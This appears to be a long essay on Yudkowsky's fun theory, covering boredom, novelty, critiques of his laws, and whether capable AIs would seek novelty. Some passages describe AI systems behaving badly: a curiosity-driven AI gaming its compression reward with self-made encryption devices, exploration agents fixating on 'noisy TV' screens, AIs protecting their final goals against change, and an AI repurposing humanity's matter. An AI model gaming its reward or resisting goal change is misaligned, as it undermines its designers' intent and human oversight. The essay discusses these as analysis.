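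In 2008 the fifth Busy Beaver value was only a conjecture. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that it is 47,176,870, the first new value in more than forty years. Many experts had assumed that it might be unattainable, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians Have Finally Found the Fifth ‘Busiest Beaver’*. The people who found it worked together online for two years. There were more than twenty of them, most without traditional academic credentials, according to Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*.

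The known lower bound on the sixth Busy Beaver number has risen since Yudkowsky gave it as about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹. By 2022 it was too large to write out in decimal notation, even with a digit on every atom in the cosmos. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that one contributor raised it twice within nine days in June 2025.

This history fits Yudkowsky's picture in one respect, because a problem that looked impossible turned out to be solvable but extremely difficult, and a group of mostly amateurs chose to spend two years on it. It also shows that insights may be sparse. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, one after another, and it took far fewer new ideas than that. A laptop can check the whole proof in about ten hours, according to bbchallenge's own announcement, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*.

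Much larger machines give firmer support to the claim that new ideas will always be necessary. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, describes a 493-state machine that never stops, though the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove this, even with a strong extra axiom about infinite sets. A mathematician would have to go beyond those axioms to find BB(493). The mathematics guarantees that new ideas will be necessary, but not that anyone would enjoy having them. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that an eternity with slightly larger Turing machines doesn't sound like an adventure. He replies that he has dealt with only one problem with Peer's life, the shortage of novelty.

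### A formula for fun

*Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives a more formal treatment of whether fun space is infinite. It represents a mind by a string of symbols *x* and a piece of information by another string *y*, and defines a true-or-false function fun(*x*, *y*). The function is true if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and either has never done so before ("novelty fun") or enjoys working the information out ("process fun"), or both.

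A biologist who discovers a beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Leonhard Euler already knew from Euclid that there are infinitely many primes, so finding a different proof could give him process fun. For most people, washing the dishes gives neither kind. Because minds and pieces of information can both be numbered, they can be arranged in an infinite table with a row for each mind and a column for each piece of information. An entry is marked true if that mind finds that information fun. A person has an infinite fun space if their row contains infinitely many true entries.

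Ziesche and Yampolskiy could not prove that any human row does. They think it almost certain that some don't, since people differ in ability, time and resources. They are optimistic because technology has given people more free time and more things to experience, and they expect people with longer lives and better minds to have access to still more. Such people might find old challenges too easy, but they could gain knowledge that no one can reach now.

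The formula doesn't quite match this discussion. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that plenty of new information is boring, yet their definition counts any new information that a mind can understand as fun. It also counts repetition if the mind enjoys the process. Peer understands table legs and loves carving them, so every table-leg entry in his row is true. He may well have an infinite fun space on this definition, and Yudkowsky's complaint about him no longer applies. Fun theory is supposed to judge whether a mind's enjoyments are enough for a good life, but the function only records what the mind enjoys.

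### Emotional involvement in 2002

In 2002 Yudkowsky doubted that abstract problems alone could keep anyone going for a million years. He thought people would also have to care about the problems. He proposed "emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of genuinely novel problems", with emotions attached to the parts of a problem as well as to its solution.

He explained this through food. Evolution attached pleasure to taste, smell, texture and chewing, rather than giving humans a single burst of pleasure in proportion to the calories they swallowed. These features combine into a very large number of possible meals, but the meals would eventually run out, and eating no longer involves the achievement of hunting or gathering. A future mind might therefore attach similar emotions to something with no limit. For example, it could feel tension rise as it approached the solution to a problem,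 and satisfaction as it resolved each smaller difficulty. Games with many players could do the same for the social emotions.

Peer also connected his emotions to a new object. Unlike him, the minds Yudkowsky recommended have problems that keep changing, so the proposal depends entirely on novelty. Yudkowsky saw part of the difficulty. He conceded that a drive to solve the Rubik's Cube instead of eating is still arbitrary when viewed from a high enough level, though he thought the human taste for fat was both arbitrary and repetitive.

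He was also untroubled by the emotional engineering this would take. By 2009 he had become much more cautious about it.

### The thirty-one laws

*31 Laws of Fun* condenses the series into advice for authors and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might want to live. Several of the laws are about how to imagine such a world. The first is to picture a typical day for someone who has lived in Utopia for a while, because never having to work again sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant but may be dull two months later. Another is to expect parts of the future to be shocking, since Benjamin Franklin would find parts of the present horrifying. Most of the others describe what the future should contain.

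The laws on novelty and growth follow from the account of learning. People need enough new experience to match the speed at which they generalize. They should also become smarter, fast enough to make sense of their experiences but slowly enough to absorb their new intelligence. Yudkowsky wants each person's life to keep improving through pleasant surprises, so that people look forward to the future without knowing exactly what it holds.

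He wants to replace drudgery with good challenges, because making a video game easier doesn't always make it better. In *High Challenge* he imagines technological progress ending with people staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Challenge implies failure, and the law on pain limits the harm failure should do. Touching a hot stove might cause a blister, but a moment's inattention should not put anyone in a wheelchair for life.

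People in a good future should also run their own lives. Yudkowsky would rather have a world with the same stable rules for everyone than one where a benevolent power arranges each person's fate. Vastly superior minds should stay out of human pursuits, because most people dislike being overshadowed. He is also wary of extra options, because if a machine offers to carry a climber to the summit, the climb feels less real even to a climber who refuses.

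Some of the laws concern people's relations with others. Human ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where a person could hope to be the best at something and had some influence over the band's politics. Someone who competes with six billion others has little hope of either. Yudkowsky warns against giving people artificially perfect lovers, because dealing with other minds is one of the most complicated things humans do, and doing less of it would make their lives less complex. He also expects people to care about things outside themselves, even when nobody is left to rescue.

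Other conditions in Yudkowsky's fun theory are meant to keep people in contact with a real world. People need surroundings that occupy their senses and bodies as well as their brains, and he thinks the savanna where humans evolved is closer to this than a windowless office. What they do should have lasting consequences, and a series of video games doesn't add up to a life story, however good each game is. Telling people truths they could have discovered for themselves doesn't always help them.

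Finally, fun theory places limits on editing minds. Yudkowsky now regards changing emotions and personalities as far more dangerous and ethically difficult than changing bodies or surroundings. Anyone designing a future should first see what changing the environment can do, and then prefer small mental changes to large ones.

He says the list is incomplete. He didn't happen to write about humour, for instance, though a world without laughter would be sad. He also leaves "the simultaneous solution of all these design requirements" to the reader, so he doesn't show that any single world could satisfy all of them.

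*Value is Fragile* sends its readers to fun theory for these hidden details. According to the LessWrong wiki, going through them helps people see how worthless a galaxy would look if its ruler had a randomly chosen utility function. Like Frankena's list, though, the laws are better evidence that value is complex than that it is fragile. The wiki also explains that the laws themselves are supported by an appeal to readers, who are asked whether this isn't what they would want, on reflection, for themselves and others. If readers reflect and answer no, that counts against the laws.

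### Whose idea of fun?

In the first comment on Yudkowsky's post about boredom, Robin Hanson asked whether the post described the human concept of boring or Yudkowsky's own. Hanson wrote that plenty of people seem happy to go on winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

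Yudkowsky answered that these people's lives look repetitive only from a distance, since they don't eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. This is a good reply to the suggestion that such people don't need variety, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about motive, because a person can want a different film each week without wanting to learn anything. So variety might be a common human value, while only a smaller group has a special interest in learning.

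Another commenter divided computer game players into those who enjoy the same few race tracks thousands of times and those who need each new instalment of a long adventure series. He asked whether the second kind should get an ever larger share of the future's energy for ever more complicated fun. Someone replied that devoted players of the racing game may notice fresh details each time, as he did when he watched *King Kong* again. A third person objected that if watching the same film over and over counts as novelty, we need another word. The learning account does risk becoming untestable, because no one's habits could be evidence against it if any enjoyable repetition must contain some hidden lesson.

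The most thorough complaint came three years later from Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, which responded to the laws by number. Her entire response to the ninth, on surprises, was a scream. She likes to know what is coming, and once stopped a television programme halfway through to look up what would happen. When other readers pressed her, she said she would be fine with unexpectedly finding blueberries at a market, because she could have gone and looked at any time. But she can't stand somebody keeping information from her for her own good.

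Several of her other objections have the same basis. In the tenth law, Yudkowsky praises people who make their own music on flutes they whittled themselves, and she asks what happens if she wants to play the flute now and hasn't scheduled whittling until her seventeenth century. To the law about discovering truths for oneself, she replies that often she just wants people to tell her things. She doesn't see why life has to keep getting better if it is already wonderful. She also finds conflicts between the laws. A person free to plan her own life might plan a predictable one, which would go against the law on surprises. And Yudkowsky proposes to "nudge" the distributions of men's attributes and women's desires so that they match better, immediately before warning against tampering with minds.

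She worries most about enforcement. In a world built by a powerful machine, people who can't have something will know that somebody decided they shouldn't have it. A set of laws that binds everyone forever would have to be beyond criticism, and she doubts that anybody could write one. Vladimir Nesov replied that nobody should program such rules into a machine. He sees the series as training readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and thinks the machine needs a way to work out what people would want. This fits Yudkowsky's own advice to have a machine learn human values in detail. The laws then serve in his argument as examples of things that are easy to forget, and people may disagree about many of them without harm.

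Alicorn doesn't object to the law that life should contain novelty, though she warns readers not to take her silence for agreement. Her case is strongest against the laws that withhold things from people to give them a better experience. Another participant, taw, made a similar point, noting that people in written utopias never watch kitten videos, while people in a real utopia would want to spend hundreds of hours watching them.

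### The n-th puzzle and the n-th table leg

If a good future needs challenges, but its inhabitants have already solved every urgent problem, someone will have to invent new ones. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* thought that being invented would ruin the challenges. Once people can copy an insight directly from one brain to another, he argued, learning it the slow way means pretending that the fast way doesn't exist. He doubted that the universe contains enough natural problems for everyone, and he couldn't see how solving the n-th irrelevant mathematical problem is any better than making the n-th table leg. Another reader said that people study the brain to cure diseases, and asked what use solving BB(254) would be.

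A computer game designer disagreed that fun requires real adversity. He pointed out that most games pose no actual threat to the player, and that people enjoy them because they are learning new skills. Others asked what makes a challenge natural. Having children is the one evolution happened to select for, and it isn't obvious why that makes it more genuine than carving two hundred thousand table legs.

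Yudkowsky's answer has to be that learning is a terminal value. The reader who asks what use BB(254) is treats insight as a means, but if insight is good in itself, it needs no further use, just as happiness needs none. That would also distinguish the n-th puzzle from the n-th table leg, provided the puzzle teaches something. But a challenge would still feel fake when the solution is available for the asking, as Yudkowsky's own law about extra options predicts. In 2002 he was willing to switch that feeling off, and saw no philosophical problem in disconnecting the emotion that makes something feel real only if it is unavoidable. Under his later laws, designers should try changing the environment first. Here that would mean hiding the easy solution or putting it out of reach, which Alicorn objected to.

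## The view that any capable mind would seek novelty

Yudkowsky treats the human desire for novelty as an accident of evolution that machines would probably lack. Tim Tyler, who often commented on his posts, thought machines would acquire it whether or not anybody built it in. He argued that an agent will fail at its task if it keeps repeating something that has stopped working, so any agent that does science or builds spaceships needs a signal that a line of work is no longer productive. Tyler thought boredom was that signal. He argued that humans evolved it because it helps them search, and that human boredom approximates the boredom of a perfectly efficient searcher.

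If Tyler is right, the mind without boredom in *Value is Fragile* is implausible. Yudkowsky's argument needs it to be powerful enough to take over the stars, but on Tyler's account it would be too incompetent to do that. A later critic made a similar point about search. The coast guard and fruit flies both search using Lévy flights, paths that mix many short moves with an occasional long jump, and the critic said they do so because the mathematics favours it. The critic expected a superintelligence to have a better search method than either, and therefore a better form of boredom.

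*varieties of doom*, an essay on the different outcomes people mean by AI doom, extends this reasoning to human behaviour in general. It proposes assuming that a behaviour is useful for almost any goal unless there is good reason to think otherwise. A reader replied that some behaviours are by-products of useful ones, and that a machine could get the same useful result by a different mechanism, without the by-product.

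### Competition and unfinished science

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had skipped an obvious objection, that even if a mind can exist without boredom, it may lose to minds that have it. The commenter suggested looking at minds that have evolved. Spiders, sea urchins and most fish lead extremely monotonous lives, apparently without minding, while parrots, dogs, cats and humans suffer from monotony. The first group mostly have small brains, short lives and many offspring, and live in a narrow range of conditions, so they can adapt mostly through natural selection. Animals that live a long time in changing surroundings have to learn.

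The commenter then argued that intelligent minds will change their environment and, as long as they compete, keep setting each other new problems, so that only minds that go on learning will stay powerful. The commenter advised keeping the competition going and studying what it produces, instead of trying to write human values into a machine.

The evidence from animals is weak. The commenter's main reason for thinking that an animal doesn't mind boredom was that it hardly moves, and the commenter conceded that Earth has no independently evolved minds to compare. The argument also depends on rivals surviving, but Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine that has none left.

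It is also unclear whether competition rewards curiosity. Another participant noted that when computer programs compete for limited resources, the winner is typically a very simple program that copies itself or attacks quickly. Thinking uses a lot of resources, and viruses and beetles have done well on Earth without much of it. A competitive future could therefore keep changing and still contain few minds that learn.

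Another argument, which doesn't depend on competition, is that mathematics, engineering and the study of history help with almost any aim, as do games that resemble situations an agent might face later, such as an encounter with aliens. On this view, a capable agent has reason to develop both boredom and a wish for true beliefs. One commenter predicted that books about the life of a paperclip maximizer would be far more interesting than everything people have written so far, largely because the machine would have more computing power and harder problems. The commenter claimed only that a paperclip maximizer might produce more value than human history has so far, not that it would produce nearly as much as a well-designed AI.

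Another defender of this view pointed to problems that no general procedure can solve, like the Busy Beaver problem, and argued that if filling the universe with paperclips involves any of these, even a perfect paperclip maximizer will have interesting mathematics to do forever. The standard reply is that an agent often can avoid the hard cases or never meets them. For example, an agent that needs to know whether one particular program stops doesn't need a method that works for every program.

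Games provide some evidence that mastery reduces variety. Beginners have few coherent strategies and intermediate players have many, but the number shrinks again as play approaches perfection. Databases of perfect chess endgames contain moves that look arbitrary even to experts, and whose only justification is that a computer checked every possibility. Players who try to finish video games as fast as possible have found similar tricks, which may be fascinating to discover but are dull to repeat. For example, *Elden Ring* should give a skilled player hours of challenges, yet someone can finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching in place.

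These games have fixed rules, and people disagree about how closely the universe resembles them. The defender of endless mathematics conceded that a paperclip maximizer would be much less interesting if physics contained a comparable shortcut. He still thought the maximizer would have to stay intelligent if other civilizations stood in its way.

Yudkowsky responded to the prediction about interesting books that there might be nobody there to see any of it, and would definitely be nobody to be happy about it. This may be a good reason to think such a future has little worth, but it's a point about consciousness and doesn't settle whether the machine would keep doing new things.

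### Search first, then repeat

Yudkowsky answers this view more directly in "In Praise of Boredom". He accepts that any capable agent has to explore, but denies that it has to get bored to do so or that it will explore indefinitely. A paperclip maximizer would think less and make more paperclips as its research yielded smaller and smaller improvements.

A simple example shows why. Suppose an agent has *n* steps left, and at each step it can repeat an option it has tried or try a new one. Every option has a fixed payoff between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and one try reveals it. Let *m* be the best payoff so far. A new option pays 0.5 on average, so trying one costs *m* − 0.5 compared with repeating the best. It beats *m* with probability 1 − *m*, and when it does, it is better by (1 − *m*)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives an average improvement of (1 − *m*)²/2, which the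 agent collects at every later step. Another try is worthwhile as long as

*n* × (1 − *m*)²/2 > *m* − 0.5.

With 10,000 steps left and a best payoff of 0.8, a new try on average loses 0.3 immediately and adds 0.02 to each later step, or about 200 in all, so the agent keeps looking. When the best payoff is 0.99, a new try loses 0.49 and gains only about 0.5, so the agent stops at roughly this point. One option in a hundred yields more than 0.99, so the agent needs about 100 tries on average to find one. It then repeats that option for the remaining 99 per cent of the steps.

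An agent with a longer future explores more in total but spends a smaller share of its time exploring. The number of options it tries in this example is roughly the square root of the number of steps. An agent with a million steps would try about 1,000 options, which would take 0.1 per cent of its future.

One of Tyler's readers wondered whether an AI could ever be sure it had found the best moment to repeat. It wouldn't need to be sure. The agent in the example stops searching even though it knows better options exist, because finding them isn't worth the effort.

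Tyler's own illustration fits this pattern. He imagined a gold-mining machine that never gets bored with digging holes, but does get bored with scientific research that makes no profit. Such a machine is good at noticing when exploration is no longer profitable, and it responds by giving up the research and continuing to dig. Tyler may be right to call this boredom, but it leads to a repetitive future.

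The example assumes that the agent knows the highest possible payoff. Suppose instead that payoffs have no upper limit, and the chance of a new option having a payoff above *t* is 1/*t*² for every *t* above 1. An agent using the same method would then explore for about two-fifths of its time on average, however long its future was, because there would always be a reasonable chance of finding something much better. Yudkowsky's forecast therefore suits goals that soon reach a limit, such as making as many paperclips as physics allows from a given amount of matter. It is less certain for a goal whose best outcomes are rare and far better than the rest.

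### When the world keeps changing

An agent also has reason to keep exploring if payoffs change over time. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance at each step that all the payoffs change at random, and that the agent notices when they do. A good option lasts about 100 steps on average, so the agent searches as though it had only 100 steps left. It settles for a payoff of about 0.91, which takes about ten tries to find. It has to start again whenever the payoffs change, so it spends about a tenth of its time exploring for as long as the changes continue. Faster change doesn't always lead to more useful exploration, because if the payoffs changed at every step, the agent would have no time to benefit from what it found.

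A mature civilization without rivals would face something like the unchanging case. The laws of physics stay the same, so the best way to harvest one star will also work on the next star of the same kind. A powerful civilization could also remove many other sources of surprise. With rivals, its situation would be more like the changing case, because each side would keep inventing things the others had to respond to. The argument from competition and Yudkowsky's reply could therefore both be correct, each for a different future, and the disagreement is largely about whether one agent will end up in control.

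Even in a changing world, the minds whose lives are supposed to matter could leave the exploring to something else. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, over and over, while AIs without feelings look for a better one. Another commenter suggested that endless replay seems bad to people because a mind in a loop can't prepare for catastrophes, and that human values may be simpler than they look if many of them serve to keep options open. But Yudkowsky's aliens could leave their defence to the AIs too. Most people would probably still dislike the repetition in the aliens' lives, which suggests that this dislike is no longer only about safety.

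### What human boredom tracks

Experiments support Tyler's idea that human boredom is related to search. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) asked 25 students to predict numbers between 0 and 100 in three kinds of game and to rate how bored they were. In the first kind, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so the students could improve with practice. In the second, the screen showed each number in advance. In the third, the numbers were completely random, so there was nothing to learn.

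The students were most bored by the games that gave them the answers. *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, reports an average boredom rating of about 80 for these games, 63 for the random games and 41 for the games they could learn, although the middle position of the random games was not statistically significant. Students were less bored when their prediction errors changed more during a game. The strength of this relationship is uncertain, because the change accounts for 58 per cent of the variation in boredom according to the thesis but 26 per cent according to the paper.

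In a second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and start another. They stayed longest in the games where they could learn something. They left the games that showed the answers much sooner, even though those games paid best, and Geana estimates that leaving early cost them one or two dollars. In a pilot study, people still quit a monotonous task too early to maximize their earnings when the payment was as high as 40 dollars, about three times the normal amount.

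The third experiment tested whether boredom also depends on what else a person could be doing. Forty students spent twenty minutes choosing between two gambling options, one of which they knew less about. Geana and colleagues told some of them that they would watch an interesting video afterwards, and others that they would count the words in an article about mathematical typography. The students expecting the video rated the gambling as more boring. Students who were more bored also chose the less familiar option more often, but only in games long enough to use what they learned. The next task didn't change the value of exploring in the current one, so the students seem to have applied a general sense of what else was available where it wasn't relevant.

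Tyler could point out that boredom in these experiments rises when there is little to learn and goes with a greater readiness to explore. But students who earned efficiently would have stayed in the games that showed them the answers. Geana and colleagues offer two explanations for why the students left. The students may have been learning to recognize the different kinds of game more quickly, or they may have had a general bias towards exploring, which is useful in the outside world even when it doesn't help in the laboratory. The second explanation is close to Yudkowsky's view that a useful habit turned into something people want for its own sake.

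Geana also built a mathematical model in which leaving a game early can be a good strategy. The simulated agent moves between games whose averages differ but are drawn from one larger distribution. By leaving a game it already understands, it gives up some reward but learns more about the whole set, which improves its first guesses in later games. The agent that left early learned the overall average faster than one that always stayed to the end, and noticed sooner when its environment had changed.

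However, the model predicts that the agent will stay longer in each game as it becomes more certain about the whole environment, but the students left their last ten games sooner than their first ten. They may have been tired. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who thinks human boredom closely approximates efficient search, because an efficient searcher should stay longer as it learns.

### Rewarding a machine for learning

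Designers sometimes build a reward for novelty into a machine. A program rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never reach it by chance, so they add a smaller reward for encountering surprises along the way. This supports the view that capable agents need to explore, but what counts as a surprise for these programs can be very different from what surprises us. One common design rewards the program whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. In 2018, researchers placed television screens showing unpredictable images in virtual mazes and found that such programs lingered in front of the screens instead of exploring. This failure became known as the "noisy TV" problem.

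Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, had already proposed a measure of curiosity that avoids this by rewarding a program for getting better at prediction rather than for predicting badly. Persistent noise then gives no reward, because the program never gets better at predicting it. Geana and colleagues based their first experiment on this theory, which implies that people should be bored both by things they have fully learned and by things nobody could learn.

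At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed a version of this measure as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. The AI would try to get better at compressing its sensory data. Discovering a law of nature, for example, lets a mind replace a long list of observations with a short rule and a few starting values. He expected such an AI to do science and create art.

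According to Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested during the questions afterwards that the AI would do something else, such as building devices that choose a secret key, use it to encrypt a very simple string of ones and zeros, and later reveal the key. Suppose the string is a million zeros and the key is 256 bits long. The encrypted string looks random until the device reveals the key, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the AI has the key, it needs only a few hundred, so it has gained almost a million bits of compression. It can then repeat the process with a new key.

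Each string in this scheme is new to the AI, and each key helps it compress what it has seen. Schmidhuber's measure therefore scores the thousandth device as highly as the first, although the AI has nothing left to learn about how the devices work. Yudkowsky's mid-level novelty would exclude this because it requires a lesson the mind hasn't already had, but he never defined it as precisely as Schmidhuber defined his measure. Yudkowsky's counterexample is strong evidence that a machine with some taste for novelty won't necessarily share ours, which counts against the hope that any workable form of curiosity would be good enough.

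### Curiosity as a calculation

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that an AI has to investigate its surroundings to be effective, but they think their opponents offer a false choice between a mind that delights in discovery and a mind that never tries to find anything out. A third kind of mind would estimate the value of information, meaning how much better its decisions would be if it knew something. The inequality above is a small example of this, since it compares what the agent expects to gain from a new option with what it gives up by trying it, and has no term for feelings.

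An obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a surprise in advance. Someone who notices an odd patch of ground might dig there out of curiosity and find buried treasure, even though they would have calculated that digging wasn't worth the effort. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that a machine could learn from such cases that strange things sometimes turn out to be useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and make a policy of investigating them when doing so takes little effort. Human curiosity also isn't especially well tuned to useful knowledge. People long enjoyed the idea that Thor caused lightning, while many students find the mathematics of lightning dull even though it has far more practical value.

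The pleasure of curiosity would give a machine a reason to become curious only if the machine already wanted pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adopting curiosity for this reason to taking a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to get into cars, and the drug wouldn't make them better at buying groceries. It might make them worse at it if they stayed in the car park opening and closing the door.

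They make the same argument about boredom, using an AI that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It can't calculate the best recipe, so it has to test different ones. With a billion galaxies available, it might use one galaxy and a million years to test every plausible cheesecake, without making the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would use every other galaxy to make the best cheesecake it had found. It would also have used the first galaxy to investigate any technology that might help, so it wouldn't have neglected any science that mattered to its goal.

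In this example, the commenter who expected interesting books about the paperclip maximizer could still be right. A galaxy devoted to experiments could contain more discoveries than all of human history and still be only a billionth of what the AI controlled, so there would be very little novelty compared with what the same resources could have supported.

If Anyone Builds It concedes that AIs might not rely on pure calculation. Current language models could end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and an AI rewarded early on for exploring could develop its own instincts about what to investigate. Yudkowsky and Soares think these instincts would probably differ from human curiosity, and that an AI might later replace them with something more efficient. A participant in a separate discussion expected a similar approach to work best for AIs resembling humans.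 Boredom would help such an AI during its "childhood", and designers who cared only about its abilities would let it fade once the AI had learned better ways to decide what to do next.

An AI that has come to want novelty for its own sake is less likely to replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation, because Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals applies to curiosity as much as to paperclips. *If Anyone Builds It* allows for this, since it expects the more efficient method only where the AI has no preference for doing things the emotional way. Whether an AI wants novelty would then depend on its training, and intelligence alone would neither guarantee that desire nor rule it out.

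Even an AI that did value interesting things might not keep humans around. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could almost always use the same matter and energy to make something that interested it more, such as other minds to study. This would be a disaster for humans, but an AI that kept creating new minds because they fascinated it would not be replaying the same experience over and over.

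## The view that endless repetition of bliss would be no loss

In "In Praise of Boredom", Yudkowsky warned that aliens with no fear of repetition might turn themselves into orgasmium. One commenter saw no reason why humans shouldn't do the same, at least after meeting their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Another expected that people would be able to remove the emotion of boredom by the time anyone had enough experience to find everything boring.

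For a hedonist, the value of a moment depends entirely on how it feels, so if the millionth moment of bliss feels exactly like the first, it is just as good. If every moment in a life of repeated bliss scores 100 for pleasure and the moments in a varied life average 80, a hedonist will ask what makes up for the missing 20. The pleasure people take in variety can't make up the difference, because the 80 already includes it.

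On this view boredom, like toothache, is unpleasant but useful. It makes people look for something better, so a mind that has already found the best thing is better off without it. Yudkowsky worries that nobody would be left to want boredom back, but a hedonist would take that as a sign that removing it had worked.

Hedonism doesn't favour repetition for its own sake, though. A million different moments that all scored 100 would be just as good, and people who knew how to make one experience blissful forever could probably do the same for many other experiences. A hedonist would prefer the replay only if variety reduced total pleasure, perhaps because a varied life needs memory that the same computer could use for more bliss. So anyone who is unsure about hedonism has a reason to choose variety wherever it would sacrifice little pleasure.

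People who argue about the replay often confuse three questions: whether a repeated experience would feel worse, whether it would be worth less even if it felt the same, and whether an exact copy of an experience adds anything. For example, someone could think the replay would feel perfect to the end and still consider it a waste.

### Editing boredom out

*Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues in detail for removing boredom. It accepts that boredom has been useful, partly because boredom drives scientific progress. But it argues that further progress may one day do so little for people that they would gain more from constant pleasure. They could then edit boredom out, or let each person decide when to feel it. The essay points out that people already manage their emotions by avoiding company that makes them angry or miserable. If complete control over emotions made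 life too predictable to be exciting, people could change that reaction too.

The essayist takes the idea further than most defenders would, arguing that a society that knew the best genes and the best upbringing would give them to every child, because giving any child less would seem unfair. Everyone would then grow up identical. The essayist admits feeling some horror when this thought first came up, during a heated argument about *Brave New World*, but attributes it to habit. On this view, a reasonably smart person from the past would also be horrified by the present, but would probably agree after some thought that life had improved.

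That comparison assumes that people who understood the identical paradise would come to like it, which is the point in dispute. One commenter was sure they wouldn't. This commenter held creativity as a terminal value and considered living in a steady state, or in a repeating cycle of states, morally equivalent to death. The essayist asked what the commenter would do if there were no exciting truths left to discover, but people could feel the same thrill directly. The commenter replied that they would rather die, and compared the offer to a drug that makes people happy forever but cuts them off from reality.

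Others defended variety as a means to other goods. People might enjoy having friends who aren't clones of themselves, and a population of identical people would be vulnerable to the same diseases. The essayist could answer both points with more engineering, since people could edit their taste in friends and AIs could guard against disease. Only the commenter who valued creativity for its own sake raised an objection that no further editing could meet, but this commenter conceded that it was a value judgement.

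*Against Against Boredom* tries to explain with a small model what editing would leave out. An agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within its reach. Let V(*t*) be the number of states it can reach at time *t*, and R(*t*) the pleasure it feels. It feels pleasure when V rises and pain when V falls, and a constant *c* sets how it feels when nothing changes. In the simplest version,

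R(*t*) = V(*t*) − V(*t* − 1) + *c*.

Suppose V, which stands for well-being in this model, has stopped rising at 1,000. If *c* is −5, the agent suffers from boredom. If someone resets *c* to +5, it feels bliss, but V is still 1,000, so the agent is no better off.

The model also offers a possible reason for evolution to make *c* negative in humans. A searcher that only ever climbs will get stuck at the top of the nearest hill. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a step down, and boredom may similarly push people to leave what they have and look for something better. The essayist replied that people with complete control over their minds wouldn't need to search, because they could make any situation feel as good as possible. Another reader objected that conditions change, as they did for the dinosaurs, and that creatures have to keep adapting to survive. The essayist would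 leave that work to AIs, but the reader thought this would make humans pets and wouldn't call it a utopia.

The model is a toy, and its author doesn't fully believe it. It also gives no reason to reject the replay. A mind that controls a galaxy could reach an immense number of future states, so its V is very high even if it chooses the same experience every time. Critics of the replay object to how little the mind does, but V measures only how much it could do.

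### Would endless life become tedious?

In a 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality, Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that endless life would come to feel bad. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has stayed 42 for three hundred years by taking an elixir. She has grown bored and cold, and she dies after refusing another dose. Williams thinks her boredom was more than bad luck, because everything that could happen to a woman of her character, and make sense to her, had already happened.

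Williams thought that people have reason to go on living because they have categorical desires, which don't depend on assuming they will be alive. Wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up can be a desire of this kind, while most people want to eat tomorrow only if they will be alive. He argued that someone whose character stays the same will eventually run out of categorical desires. Someone whose character keeps changing might never be bored, but Williams doubted that a person today has much reason to look forward to a life with such different aims. This is a problem for fun theory too, since Yudkowsky wants people to keep growing into smarter and different minds.

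John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. A man who climbs a mountain to prove to himself that he can may never need to climb it again. But people return to good food, sex, music and prayer throughout their lives, and Fischer saw no reason they should ever stop, as long as they spread these pleasures out and mixed them with others. One of Yudkowsky's commenters made a similar point about strawberries. Strawberries eaten every six months may not be as good as the first time, but it isn't obvious that they keep getting worse.

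Fischer's argument is encouraging for people who want to live for a very long time, but it gives little support to the view that endlessly repeating one blissful experience would be no loss. The pleasures he describes stay fresh because other experiences come between them, and a mind that eats the same strawberry at every moment has no such intervals.

In their 2009 article "Immortality without Boredom", Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa question whether repetition could produce the kind of boredom Williams's argument requires. They distinguish situational boredom, such as boredom during a dull lecture, from habitual boredom, in which a person finds nothing in life interesting. Elina Makropulos has the habitual kind. Repetition easily explains why someone would tire of a particular activity, but Bortolotti and Nagasawa find no good argument that it must eventually make a person tire of everything.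 If they are right, an immortal could often be bored by particular activities and still find life interesting.

No experiment can test an endless life, but psychologists have tested how well people predict what repetition will feel like. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants in total. In the first three, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. Those who repeated the activity enjoyed it more than the others had predicted, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time.

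The drop in enjoyment varied between studies. According to Chicago Booth, O'Brien's business school, visitors who saw the museum exhibit twice enjoyed both visits equally. In the film study, students received 20 dollars to watch a film at home that they had chosen, hadn't seen and expected to like. Everyday Psych's *Repeat* reports that those who watched the same film again the next night enjoyed it less the second time, but more than the other students had predicted.

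People will also pay to avoid repetition. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants watched a short virtual walking tour of a city, then chose between watching it again and seeing a different city. Ninety-two per cent chose the different city, and most were willing to give up part of their payment for it, 12 per cent on average. O'Brien found that watching the first tour again would have been just as enjoyable. In another study, 61 of 81 people who had played a game for five minutes preferred to spend the next ten on their phones, although people who kept playing ended up happier.

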